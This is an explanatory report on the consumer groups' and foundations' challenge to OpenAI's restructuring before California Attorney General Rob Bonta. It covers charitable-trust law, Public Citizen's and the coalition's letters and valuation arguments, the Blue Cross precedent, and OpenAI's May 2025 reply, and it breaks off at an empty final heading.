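# The consumer groups' challenge to OpenAI's restructuring before California's Attorney General, and Consumer Watchdog's part in it

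## Consumer Watchdog, OpenAI's nonprofit and the Attorney General's powers

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity. From January 2024, consumer advocates, foundations and labor unions asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stop it from moving charitable assets into private hands. Charitable assets are money, property and rights that a nonprofit may use only for its stated charitable purpose. The largest coalition wanted Bonta to take OpenAI to court. He investigated and negotiated instead, and in October 2025 he signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) listing his conditions for not opposing the company's restructuring.

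Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had won would ensure that the charitable assets were used as intended. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), published by a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained between them. Bonta has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a complaint on 15 November 2026 about cybersecurity incidents, in which he accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

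### From charity to shareholder

In December 2015, a group that included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Altman said at the time that they chose a nonprofit because a profit motive would create the wrong incentives. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025.

Much of the later dispute stems from one clause in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), signed by about sixty leaders of foundations, unions and nonprofits, reproduces the clause. Under it, the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and none of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, officer, member or any other private person. Those purposes were to fund the research, development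 and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to release that technology as open source "when applicable".

The clause covers property of every kind, which matters because the nonprofit's cash was modest. Backers promised $1 billion in 2015, but it is unclear how much of that arrived. Musk and OpenAI both put Musk's contribution at $44 or $45 million, and in 2018 the nonprofit received almost $50 million in donations and grants. By 2019 its research, its software and the team that had produced them were more valuable than its cash. The petitioners argue that all of these were charitable property too.

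Research on this scale cost more than donors were giving. In March 2019 OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of the staff, the existing work and the computing resources into it. They called the arrangement "capped profit". Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the new company.

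After 2019, then, the nonprofit owned two main things: the power to direct the business, and a claim on whatever profits were left once the investors had reached their caps. How much that claim was worth depended on the deals that followed. Microsoft invested $1 billion, then $2 billion, then another $10 billion. The terms are not fully public. According to the reports that the petitioners cite, Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and 49 percent after that up to a cap of apparently $92 billion, while the nonprofit received 2 percent. On those figures the business would have to earn about $17 billion in profit before Microsoft even had its money back. The nonprofit's claim would pay almost nothing for years and would pay enormously only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. (The petitioners suspected that the caps might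 never bind at all.)

The nonprofit also rewrote its purposes in 2020. The new certificate made its specific purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The certificate also replaced the promise to seek open-source release with a looser promise to distribute the technology for the public benefit.

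The nonprofit's control faced a serious test in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft and much of the staff threatened to act against the decision. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), an earlier letter from many of the same signatories, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and the directors who had opposed him resigned. Microsoft gained an observer's seat on the reconstituted board but gave it up eight months later under antitrust scrutiny. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

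The episode did not change the nonprofit board's formal control of the company. But the board had used its most basic power, dismissing the chief executive, and had been unable to uphold its decision. The petitioners saw this as investors overruling a charity. That is a fair description of Microsoft's role, but the employees' motives are harder to judge, because they had money at stake but may also simply have disagreed with the board.

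Pressure on OpenAI to adopt a conventional structure grew through 2024, when it lost about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion. In October it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The press reported that this investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its existing for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, which carry no cap on returns, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing company for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health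 care, education and science.

That last point turned a dispute about governance into one about charitable property. The charity directed the company under the 2019 structure, but under the plan it would be a rich shareholder in a company that other people directed. Not For Private Gain compares the two arrangements and lists "management-level" control by the nonprofit before the plan and none under it. The legal duty of the people in charge would also change. A charity's directors have no stockholders to consider, but Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

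### Why a California official had a say

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and American courts normally leave a corporation's internal affairs to the state that chartered it. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 December 2024 and later issued a separate statement of no objection to the restructuring. California's claim rested on a different body of law.

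When a nonprofit accepts property for charitable purposes, a charitable trust binds that property to those purposes. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustee misbehaves, but a charitable trust for the benefit of humanity has no particular beneficiaries, so the common law makes the state's attorney general responsible for enforcing it. The California Supreme Court said in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) that the Attorney General "has primary responsibility for the enforcement of charitable trusts". This also explains why so much of the campaign consisted of letters to Bonta. The coalition told him that only his office had the authority to achieve what the coalition was asking for.

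California has written these powers into its Government Code, in a statute that begins at section 12580 and has the title Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. Three of its provisions carried most of the weight:

- Section 12582.1 defines a charitable corporation as any California nonprofit with charitable purposes, and extends the term to any "similar foreign corporation" that operates or owns property in California for purposes of that kind. "Foreign" here means from outside California, so a Delaware charity with its offices in San Francisco qualifies.
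- Section 12588 lets the Attorney General investigate whether a charitable corporation is carrying out its purposes. He may order people to give information under oath and to hand over books, papers and evidence of assets and liabilities.
- Section 12598 gives the Attorney General the primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in California and for protecting "assets held by charitable trusts and public benefit corporations".

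The term "public benefit corporation" in section 12598 refers to a type of nonprofit under California law, not to a for-profit Delaware PBC like the one OpenAI planned to create.

The coalition had several facts tying OpenAI to California. The nonprofit registered to do business there on 7 January 2016, registered with the Attorney General's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017, gave a California address on its tax returns, and built up its assets while working in the state. Because the nonprofit was chartered in Delaware, the petitioners also relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeals court held that the internal affairs rule gives way when another state has a "more significant relationship" to the parties and the transaction. They proposed that Delaware law govern matters such as bylaws and board meetings, and that California law govern the trust over the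 assets.

*Lidow* concerned a dismissed chief executive rather than a charity, so the petitioners were stretching it somewhat. The definition in section 12582.1 seems a stronger basis for their argument, because it expressly covers out-of-state charities and doesn't require weighing one state's interest against another's. OpenAI's registration as a charity in California also supports their argument.

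The sections above let Bonta investigate and then ask a court to intervene. This differs slightly from Fortune's description of the restructuring as something that needed his approval. The legislature had gone further for health care. After a wave of nonprofit hospitals and insurers became businesses, it passed a law in 1996 that requires the Attorney General's written consent before such a conversion can go ahead. The coalition cited that law as a precedent, but OpenAI was not a health care provider.

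Bonta's lack of a formal veto may have mattered little in practice. OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. A lawsuit that delayed the plan could have cost OpenAI a good part of that money, so the threat of one gave Bonta a strong bargaining position.

Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 with questions about the conversion, three weeks before the company published its plan. CalMatters (2025) reported the inquiry the following month, and The Markup (2025) carried the same report on 23 January. Three days after the letter, the California Department of Justice issued a routine warning to holiday donors, *Ahead of the Holiday Season, Attorney General Bonta Issues Charity Consumer Alert* (2024). The alert did not concern OpenAI, but it described powers that also apply to OpenAI's nonprofit.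 The Attorney General has primary oversight of charities in California, and he may investigate and take legal action against those that misuse charitable assets.

The investigation may have begun before the letter. Bonta said in his statement of 28 October 2025 that the investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would put its start around April 2024. By then he had already received letters about OpenAI, though not from Consumer Watchdog.

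### Consumer Watchdog

Harvey Rosenfield founded Consumer Watchdog in 1985 and wrote Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure that brought California's car and home insurance rates under regulation. The group is still best known for its work on insurance. It is based in Santa Monica, and its president is Jamie Court. Consumer Watchdog's *Our Issues* lists AI under privacy, along with surveillance and control over personal information.

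Consumer Watchdog's work on AI has mostly concerned particular uses of the technology. Its *Latest Privacy Releases* includes a report on how AI at Wall Street banks could cause a financial crisis, objections to the expansion of driverless taxis, and commentary on California's draft rules for automated decisions. The group also wrote to the California Attorney General and the state's privacy agency about Clearview AI's facial recognition software, which it called "a clear and present danger" to privacy. In other posts from 2024, included in *Privacy*, it complained that legislators were weakening California's AI bills and welcomed a ruling that Google was a monopoly.

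Consumer Watchdog mentions OpenAI in passing in this work. When OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies made voluntary safety pledges to the Biden administration in 2023, the group dismissed the agreement as closer to public relations than to meaningful action. A year later, the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the largest AI models. In Consumer Watchdog's *Will Newsom Sign These Tech Bills?*, Justin Kloczko, who covers technology for the group, then named OpenAI among the companies that still disliked the bill after amendments.

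Searches of Consumer Watchdog's website and of the press found no statement by the group on OpenAI's restructuring between 2024 and 2026, including on OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025 and Bonta's agreement that October. Its name is not on the coalition letter of 29 January 2025 or the petition of 9 April 2025.

The consumer-group letters pressing Bonta over OpenAI came from Public Citizen, a Washington organization founded by Ralph Nader. It is easy to confuse with Consumer Watchdog because both are consumer advocates and Rosenfield worked with Nader before starting Consumer Watchdog, but they are separate organizations and Public Citizen alone wrote these letters. It first wrote to Bonta in January 2024, asking him to investigate whether he should seek the nonprofit's dissolution. A year later, the California coalition pointed him to Public Citizen's work in its own first letter.

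That coalition had 27 organizations behind it in January 2025 and considerably more by April. The petition's signatories included The California Endowment, Omidyar Network, the Kapor Foundation, the Teamsters' California public affairs council and United Domestic Workers, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* put the number of labor and nonprofit organizations at more than 50. The coalition later took the name EyesOnOpenAI, which was still new when Encode (2025), an AI policy group, used it in a press release on 4 August. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the coalition, under its new name, again called on the Attorney General to investigate.

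### Who wrote to Bonta, and when

- **9 January 2024:** Public Citizen, in a first letter whose date Public Citizen gives in its fourth.
- **March 2024:** Public Citizen, second letter.
- **June 2024:** Public Citizen, third letter, which it announced in Public Citizen's *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*.
- **September 2024:** Public Citizen, fourth letter.
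- **12 December 2024:** Meta, the owner of Facebook and a competitor of OpenAI.
- **December 2024:** Public Citizen, fifth letter.
- **29 January 2025:** the California coalition. The first page of its letter bears the date 2024 by mistake.
- **9 April 2025:** the California coalition, with its petition.
- **Spring 2025:** former OpenAI employees and others, to Bonta and Jennings.
- **15 May 2025:** OpenAI, answering the coalition in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).
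- **Before the agreement of October 2025:** Public Citizen, to Bonta and Jennings, after OpenAI announced a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit.
- **After the agreement:** EyesOnOpenAI, asking Bonta to reopen it, in a letter that the Economic Security Project publicized.

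## The case for protecting OpenAI's charitable assets

Public Citizen and the California coalition both relied on the legal premise that a charity's property stays dedicated to its purpose, so nobody may take it private without paying the charity its full value. Public Citizen argued from early 2024 that OpenAI had already become a for-profit business in practice and owed the payment that a conversion would require. The coalition argued a year later that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust several times, and that Bonta should sue before it did so again.

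### Public Citizen's letters

Robert Weissman, who led Public Citizen, signed its letters. In the first, Public Citizen (2024) asked for an investigation, and possibly dissolution, under a California law that lets the Attorney General ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that has failed to carry out its purposes. Dissolution would have ended the charity and passed its assets, including the value of its control over the business, to another charity with similar aims, without shutting down ChatGPT.

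Weissman's main evidence was Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. He saw it as a contest between the nonprofit and the for-profit that the nonprofit lost, although the law required it to win. The employees who threatened to resign stood to benefit from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the dismissal had been about the board's ability to supervise the company. Weissman concluded that the directors had probably lost their seats for doing their job. He also admitted that outsiders could not see clearly how OpenAI's companies fitted together, so he asked for an investigation first.

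In a second letter, on 5 March, Public Citizen (2024) cited an Axios report that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund that OpenAI managed but had not invested in. The fund had just put a reported $5 million into Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, alongside a research partnership between Figure and OpenAI. Weissman objected that the nonprofit seemed to play no part in these arrangements, though he said he was making no claim about Altman's personal gain.

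The same letter repeated a more serious point from Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. A board friendly to investors could therefore leave the most valuable technology with Microsoft by never declaring that OpenAI had reached it.

Weissman (2024), in *June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General*, turned to safety. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the long-term safety of advanced AI. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, less than a year after its launch, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Toner, meanwhile, had said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. (The coalition's petition later attached this story to GPT-2, an older model, but Toner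 was talking about ChatGPT.)

The June letter also listed deals between OpenAI and companies in which Altman had invested. OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested $375 million. His stake in Reddit rose by $69 million after Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI. Altman had reportedly recused himself from the Helion talks, and OpenAI said its independent directors had approved the Reddit deal.

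Much of this evidence came from press reports and a hostile litigant's complaint. Some of it would fit a badly supervised company as well as a captured charity. The evidence made a good case for an investigation by the Attorney General, but a weaker one for dissolving anything immediately.

### Putting a price on control

By September 2024 the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control altogether, and the argument moved to money. The nonprofit's own accounts were no guide, since they showed only about $18.5 million in assets. In its letter of 30 September, Public Citizen (2024) told Bonta that the true figure was "well north of $30 billion". It reached the $30 billion from two numbers:

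- **The price of the company.** OpenAI was closing a funding round that reportedly valued the for-profit at $150 billion.
- **The control premium.** This is the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to direct a company, beyond the value of its shares. Public Citizen put the normal range at 20 to 30 percent of the company's value.

A premium of 20 to 30 percent on $150 billion is $30 billion to $45 billion. Public Citizen worked from the premium because OpenAI had said plainly that the nonprofit controlled the for-profit, but had not disclosed how much of it the nonprofit owned. Any shares the nonprofit owned would add to the total. Weissman called $30 billion "the baseline" in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025).

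In an ordinary takeover, shareholders split the premium in proportion to their holdings. Public Citizen assigned all of it to the nonprofit, which is reasonable because the nonprofit had all the control. It is less clear whether a range drawn from ordinary company sales fits OpenAI, and Public Citizen thought the figure should be higher. OpenAI's operating agreement put the company's duty to its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and new owners could drop that rule. The freedom to turn a mission-driven company towards profit should be worth more than the freedom to run an ordinary business somewhat better.

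The total also depends heavily on the date:

| Price of the company | Premium at 20 percent | Premium at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $86 billion (late 2023) | $17.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| $150 billion (September 2024) | $30 billion | $45 billion |
| $300 billion (early 2025) | $60 billion | $90 billion |

Using the top of the premium range instead of the bottom increases the result by half. The company's price more than tripled in about fifteen months.

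Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit compensated for its right to profits above the investors' caps, on top of the control premium. It put no number on that right, though the assumption about its value could change the total more than any other. The value depends on the odds that OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. As an illustration, a 1 percent chance of $2 trillion in profits above the caps would make the right worth $20 billion, before any discount for the long wait. A 5 percent chance would make it worth $100 billion, more than three times Public Citizen's baseline.

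The two groups' arguments weaken each other on this point. If investors were never going to reach the caps, as the coalition suspected, the right to profits above them was worth very little. The investors' behavior supports Public Citizen's argument. Reuters had reported that the new funding depended on removing the cap, and investors would hardly have insisted on removing a limit they never expected to reach. But investors who expected the cap to be removed were probably already paying for some of the profits above it, so adding the full value of those profits to a premium calculated on the $150 billion price would count some of their value twice.

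### Who should receive the payment

The press also reported that OpenAI intended to keep its nonprofit and pay it for what it gave up. Weissman objected before OpenAI confirmed the plan on 27 December 2024. He sent his next letter, Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, to both Bonta and Jennings in Delaware. Delaware had chartered the nonprofit, and its Attorney General can seek to revoke the charter of a corporation that misuses its powers. This gave Public Citizen a firmer basis for seeking dissolution than California's statute alone.

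The letter's central argument is that a fair price requires a seller who wants the most it can get and can refuse. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and was going to run the company on the other side of the deal, and the board was discussing whether to give him shares. Bloomberg reported a possible 7 percent stake, worth roughly $10 billion. Altman apparently denied this to staff, and board chair Bret Taylor said the directors had discussed equity but no specific figures.

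The nonprofit also seemed to have given away its bargaining power. Investors had reportedly invested on the understanding that its control would end within two years, though no one had yet settled what that control was worth. Weissman did not think an outside valuer would solve the problem if OpenAI paid for the valuation. This is probably the most persuasive argument in the letters, because it holds even if every director is honest.

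OpenAI was short of cash, so it would almost certainly pay the nonprofit in stock, and $30 billion of stock would be 20 percent of the company. That would probably make the nonprofit the largest shareholder and restore the influence that investors wanted to remove. Weissman expected investors to demand limits on the nonprofit's votes and on when it could sell its shares. He did not trust the existing board to negotiate those limits for the charity.

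### The coalition's petition

In their first letter to Bonta, in January 2025, the San Francisco Foundation and its allies argued that OpenAI's plan was unlawful on its face because it would put charitable assets under directors who also had to weigh shareholders' interests. The coalition was willing to accept a restructuring if the charitable assets were independently valued and governed.

By 9 April the coalition wanted a lawsuit. The San Francisco Foundation and its co-signers filed a petition that day alleging a series of breaches, beginning with the 2019 transfer to the for-profit. The petitioners concede that this structure was "technically acceptable". Federal courts have allowed charities to put assets into ventures with private investors as long as the charity keeps control, and on paper OpenAI's nonprofit did. The petitioners say OpenAI should still have reported the transfer to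 the Attorney General under section 5913 of the Corporations Code, but they don't explain why that section would bind a Delaware corporation.

That concession is why the events of 2023 matter so much to the petition. If control was what made the 2019 transfer lawful, and November 2023 proved that control ineffective, then a for-profit has been using charitable property without the one safeguard that justified the arrangement. The logic is good, but it relies heavily on a single episode. The petitioners take that episode as evidence that the structure failed. But the directors gave way under great pressure and kept all their legal powers, so a court might instead conclude that the directors were weak.

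The petitioners also challenge the 2020 rewriting of the nonprofit's purposes, which dropped the promise to seek open-source release. They rely on *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeals court held that a corporation founded to run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics, even if the clinics were a good cause. The petitioners argue that OpenAI likewise could not use what it had built before 2020 for a revised mission. They also say the timing of the change, soon after the partnership with Microsoft began, suggests a commercial motive.

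The claim about open source is one of the petitioners' weaker ones, because the original promise applied only "when applicable" and they themselves accept that there are serious arguments against open-source AI. *Queen of Angels* looks more useful against the December 2024 plan, under which a charity founded to develop AI safely would have taken up work in health care and education.

The last alleged breach is private benefit. A tax-exempt charity's earnings may not go to private individuals, and the petitioners contrasted Microsoft's large share of future profits with the nonprofit's 2 percent. Bonta does not enforce federal tax law, so they offered the federal cases as a guide to interpreting California's rules. Investors who supply billions of dollars normally expect a return, and a high return alone does not prove abuse. It matters more whether the nonprofit's directors negotiated the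 terms at arm's length, which the petitioners did not know and asked Bonta to find out.

They also objected to the proposed PBC because it would be allowed to act for the public good but, unlike a charity, not required to. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a substantial stake sue over how a PBC's directors balance shareholders' interests with the public good, so even Delaware's Attorney General could not enforce that balance on the public's behalf.

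The petition asks for the following:

- an investigation with forensic accounting, to trace every asset the nonprofit had received, spent, invested or developed;
- an injunction, meaning a court order, to stop the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with the concerns about assets, control and purpose;
- a valuation that includes the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and comes to at least $97.4 billion;
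- the transfer of all charitable assets to new or existing charities fully independent of OpenAI.

In February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman rejected the offer at once. It was more than three times Public Citizen's baseline and about a third of the $300 billion that investors then thought the whole company was worth.

A real offer is in some ways better evidence of value than a percentage borrowed from other deals. This one came from Musk, who was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, xAI. He stood to gain from making the restructuring more expensive even if he never bought anything. The bid gave Bonta good reason to question any much lower valuation, but calling it a floor assumes that Musk's group meant to pay.

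### The Blue Cross precedent

Both groups modeled their demand for full payment on the case of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its assets to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. Community Catalyst, a health advocacy group, recounts the case in its review of such conversions, *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). State regulators first approved the transfer without requiring any payment to charity. The Department of Corporations, which oversaw health plans, later decided that this had failed to protect the charitable assets. Its commissioner refused Blue Cross's offer of $100 million. The department hired independent consultants to value the company, and after long negotiations Blue Cross gave all its assets, more than $3.2 billion in cash and stock, to two new foundations.

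One of the two, The California Endowment, now has more than $3 billion in assets. It and the California Wellness Foundation, which came out of a similar conversion by the insurer Health Net, both signed the petition about OpenAI, asking for the same kind of remedy that had created them.

The final payment was 32 times the first offer, although hard bargaining may not explain all of the increase. WellPoint's general counsel told the magazine Governing that the charities had benefited from the company's good performance. In Nevada, regulators let the state's Blue Cross plan pass to Colorado's in 1996 without valuing it first, and Nevada ended up with only $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

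Several parts of this history apply well to OpenAI. Regulators reopened a transfer they had already approved, which helps anyone who wants to revisit what OpenAI did in 2019. They rejected the company's own valuation and hired their own valuers. The new foundations took part of their payment in stock, so a charity can hold shares in the converted company if the right people run the charity.

The precedent is less helpful in showing who has the power to act. The petitioners credit the Attorney General, but in Community Catalyst's account the Department of Corporations played the larger role. Blue Cross and WellPoint needed that department's approval for their plan (Los Angeles Times, *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan*, 1996), but OpenAI had no such regulator.

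A rival's offer did not set a minimum price for Blue Cross either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants’ Deal Off*, Blue Cross's directors turned down a $4.8 billion bid for WellPoint from Blue Shield of California. Blue Cross owned 80 percent of WellPoint, so if the bid was for the whole company, it valued that stake at about $3.8 billion. The commissioner later approved a plan for a $3.2 billion charity. Bonta could therefore have followed the precedent closely and still accepted less than $97.4 billion.

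California's legislature drew on the experience when it passed the 1996 law on health care conversions. Under the California Corporations Code, the Attorney General must hold at least one public meeting before giving or refusing his consent, and he normally has 90 days to decide. He considers, among other factors, whether the deal is at fair market value, whether private persons benefit from it, and whether the proceeds will serve the original charitable trust. He can hire outside experts at the nonprofit's expense.

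The law covers nonprofits from other states, but it did not apply to OpenAI, which ran no health facility. The California Attorney General's *Final Text of Regulations* (2015) narrows the consent rule further, to facilities in California. The coalition could offer the law as a model of good procedure but could not use it to compel Bonta to hold a hearing or publish a valuation.

The analogy is weakest for OpenAI's most important asset, the nonprofit's control of the company. Blue Cross existed to provide health coverage, and a foundation with $3 billion could do similar work by making grants. OpenAI's nonprofit existed to see that AGI benefits everyone, mainly by directing the company that was trying to build it. A foundation with $30 billion could pay for a great deal of safety research, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

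Public Citizen saw this problem, and its September letter proposed conditions that had not been part of the Blue Cross case. OpenAI would pay for an independent board of experts, which would define AGI and report to the Attorney General on how close the company was to reaching it. If the board found that OpenAI had reached AGI, the company would at minimum have to license the technology free of charge to California and the federal government. Public Citizen thought there was a strong argument for transferring the technology to the state outright. Weissman admitted that the scheme was "both unorthodox and complicated". It would also have made California responsible for managing a technology that, he acknowledged, did not yet have an agreed definition.

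The coalition's petition leaves it less clear whether a new charity should receive control of OpenAI or the cash value of that control. It asks for the transfer of all charitable assets to independent charities and also for a dollar value on the right to control OpenAI. A charity that received the control itself would govern the company, but if it received the money instead, OpenAI's managers would answer to no charity, which the petitioners had strongly objected to in the PBC plan. The former employees who wrote to Bonta and Jennings that April were more concerned with control than with its price. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that they called the for-profit plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission.

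## OpenAI's reply and the agreement of October 2025

Five days after the coalition filed its petition, Bonta's office turned down another request to take OpenAI to court. This one came from Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, who were already suing the company in federal court. They had applied for relator status, which would have let them sue for breach of charitable trust in the name of the people of California. OpenAI sent the decision to the federal judge the next day, attached to its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

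Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote the refusal. Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk had not persuaded the office that his suit would benefit the public. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes Noble's more pointed reason, that it appeared "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome.

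Musk's lawyer answered that the office had misunderstood the $97.4 billion bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure. Musk's legal team asked for reconsideration and considered going to state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). Noble replied that no statute provided for reconsideration, as MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported in June.

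The refusal was a decision about Musk, and Bonta's investigation of OpenAI continued. But the refusal still hurt the coalition a little, because the petitioners had used Musk's bid as the minimum for any valuation, and Bonta's office had now questioned why Musk wanted the assets.

### The change of plan in May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, withdrawing the part of its plan that had most alarmed its former employees. Taylor and Altman said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

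OpenAI kept the rest of the December plan, including the conversion to a PBC and the replacement of capped profits with ordinary stock. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. However, if competition keeps profits below the caps, the caps do investors no harm.

Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, and Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company. SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from the investor's perspective, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete.

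Tong had reported in April that OpenAI said it had to end the nonprofit's control to raise money. Three weeks later OpenAI kept that control and the investors stayed, which cast doubt on its earlier argument. Either control had never been the real obstacle, or the control OpenAI kept in May was weaker than before. OpenAI's lawyers now blamed the unfamiliar shares for the difficulty, while its critics thought the control had become weaker.

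### The letter of 15 May

Ann O'Leary of the law firm Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz answered the petition for OpenAI in a 13-page letter to Bonta. Their best argument was about money. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion. Meta's figure was about 1,300 times what OpenAI's nonprofit received in donations and grants in 2018.

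The lawyers argued from this that the mission itself required outside capital. They said a charity that couldn't pay for computing power and researchers would fall behind, and AGI would then belong to companies with no charitable duties. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer conventional shares. Obsolete pointed out that Bloomberg had described the October 2024 round as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, because a round can attract more money than it needs and still put off many investors.

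The argument is serious, and the petitioners had accepted part of it when they conceded that the 2019 structure was technically acceptable. But it shows only that OpenAI needed capital, and the dispute was about what the charity should give up to get it. If the need for capital were enough to justify a concession, it would justify any terms the next investor asked for.

OpenAI's lawyers denied the alleged breach of charitable trust. Even if a trust covered everything the nonprofit owned, they argued, its assets now consisted mainly of its interests in the capped-profit company. It had acquired some of those interests in 2019 in exchange for its earlier assets, at a fair market value that an independent valuation supported. Because the nonprofit still held them, they argued, nobody had diverted anything. They added that the petition's precedents involved fraudulent telemarketers and charities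 that handed property to their own members.

This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI gave charitable property away, but the lawyers did not tell Bonta in this letter what the valuation figure was or who had produced it. They said OpenAI had reported the 2019 change to his office, but they cited a registration renewal from November 2020, about twenty months after the change. Even if the price was fair, the assets might no longer have served their charitable purpose. For the petitioners, that depended on whether the nonprofit had real control.

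The lawyers therefore had to defend the events of November 2023. They wrote that Microsoft had never controlled OpenAI, had no seat on the nonprofit's board and had negotiated at arm's length. They also said there was "zero support" for the suggestion that employees backed Altman for financial reasons. An anonymous former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting him told Obsolete that this was false. The former employee said that staff were about to sell shares, that "people had millions of dollars on the line", and that many feared the company would collapse if they did not sign. One person's account can't establish the motives of several hundred people, but it does contradict the lawyers' claim of "zero support".

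The lawyers replied more briefly on tax, arguing that a charity may pursue its mission through a business that also rewards investors and employees. They gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser and has had commercial deals with Google and Yahoo. The comparison is imperfect because the foundation owns all of that subsidiary, and Google and Yahoo were its customers, not its shareholders. The lawyers made a stronger point in noting that Noble, when she refused Musk's request, had left the question of tax-exempt status to the Internal Revenue Service.

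Finally, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the petition's remedies no longer fitted the facts. The petitioners wanted to stop a plan that OpenAI had dropped, and to get a valuation based on a change of control that would not happen. The lawyers also said the Blue Cross precedent did not apply, because the nonprofit itself was not converting into anything. Their complaint that the coalition had its facts wrong was unfair, since the coalition had described the plan accurately when it wrote in April. Still, the change of plan weakened the case for compensation, because Public Citizen's $30 billion baseline was a control premium and a charity that keeps control has no obvious claim to one.

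Musk's name appears almost twenty times in the letter, and the lawyers wrote that the petition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, objected that OpenAI was implying the coalition's members worked with Musk. At about the same time, OpenAI was emailing those members to propose a partnership "built on trust". It had also recruited Robert Ross, former chief executive of The California Endowment, one of the petitioners, to a commission advising on the nonprofit's charitable work.

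### How much control the nonprofit would keep

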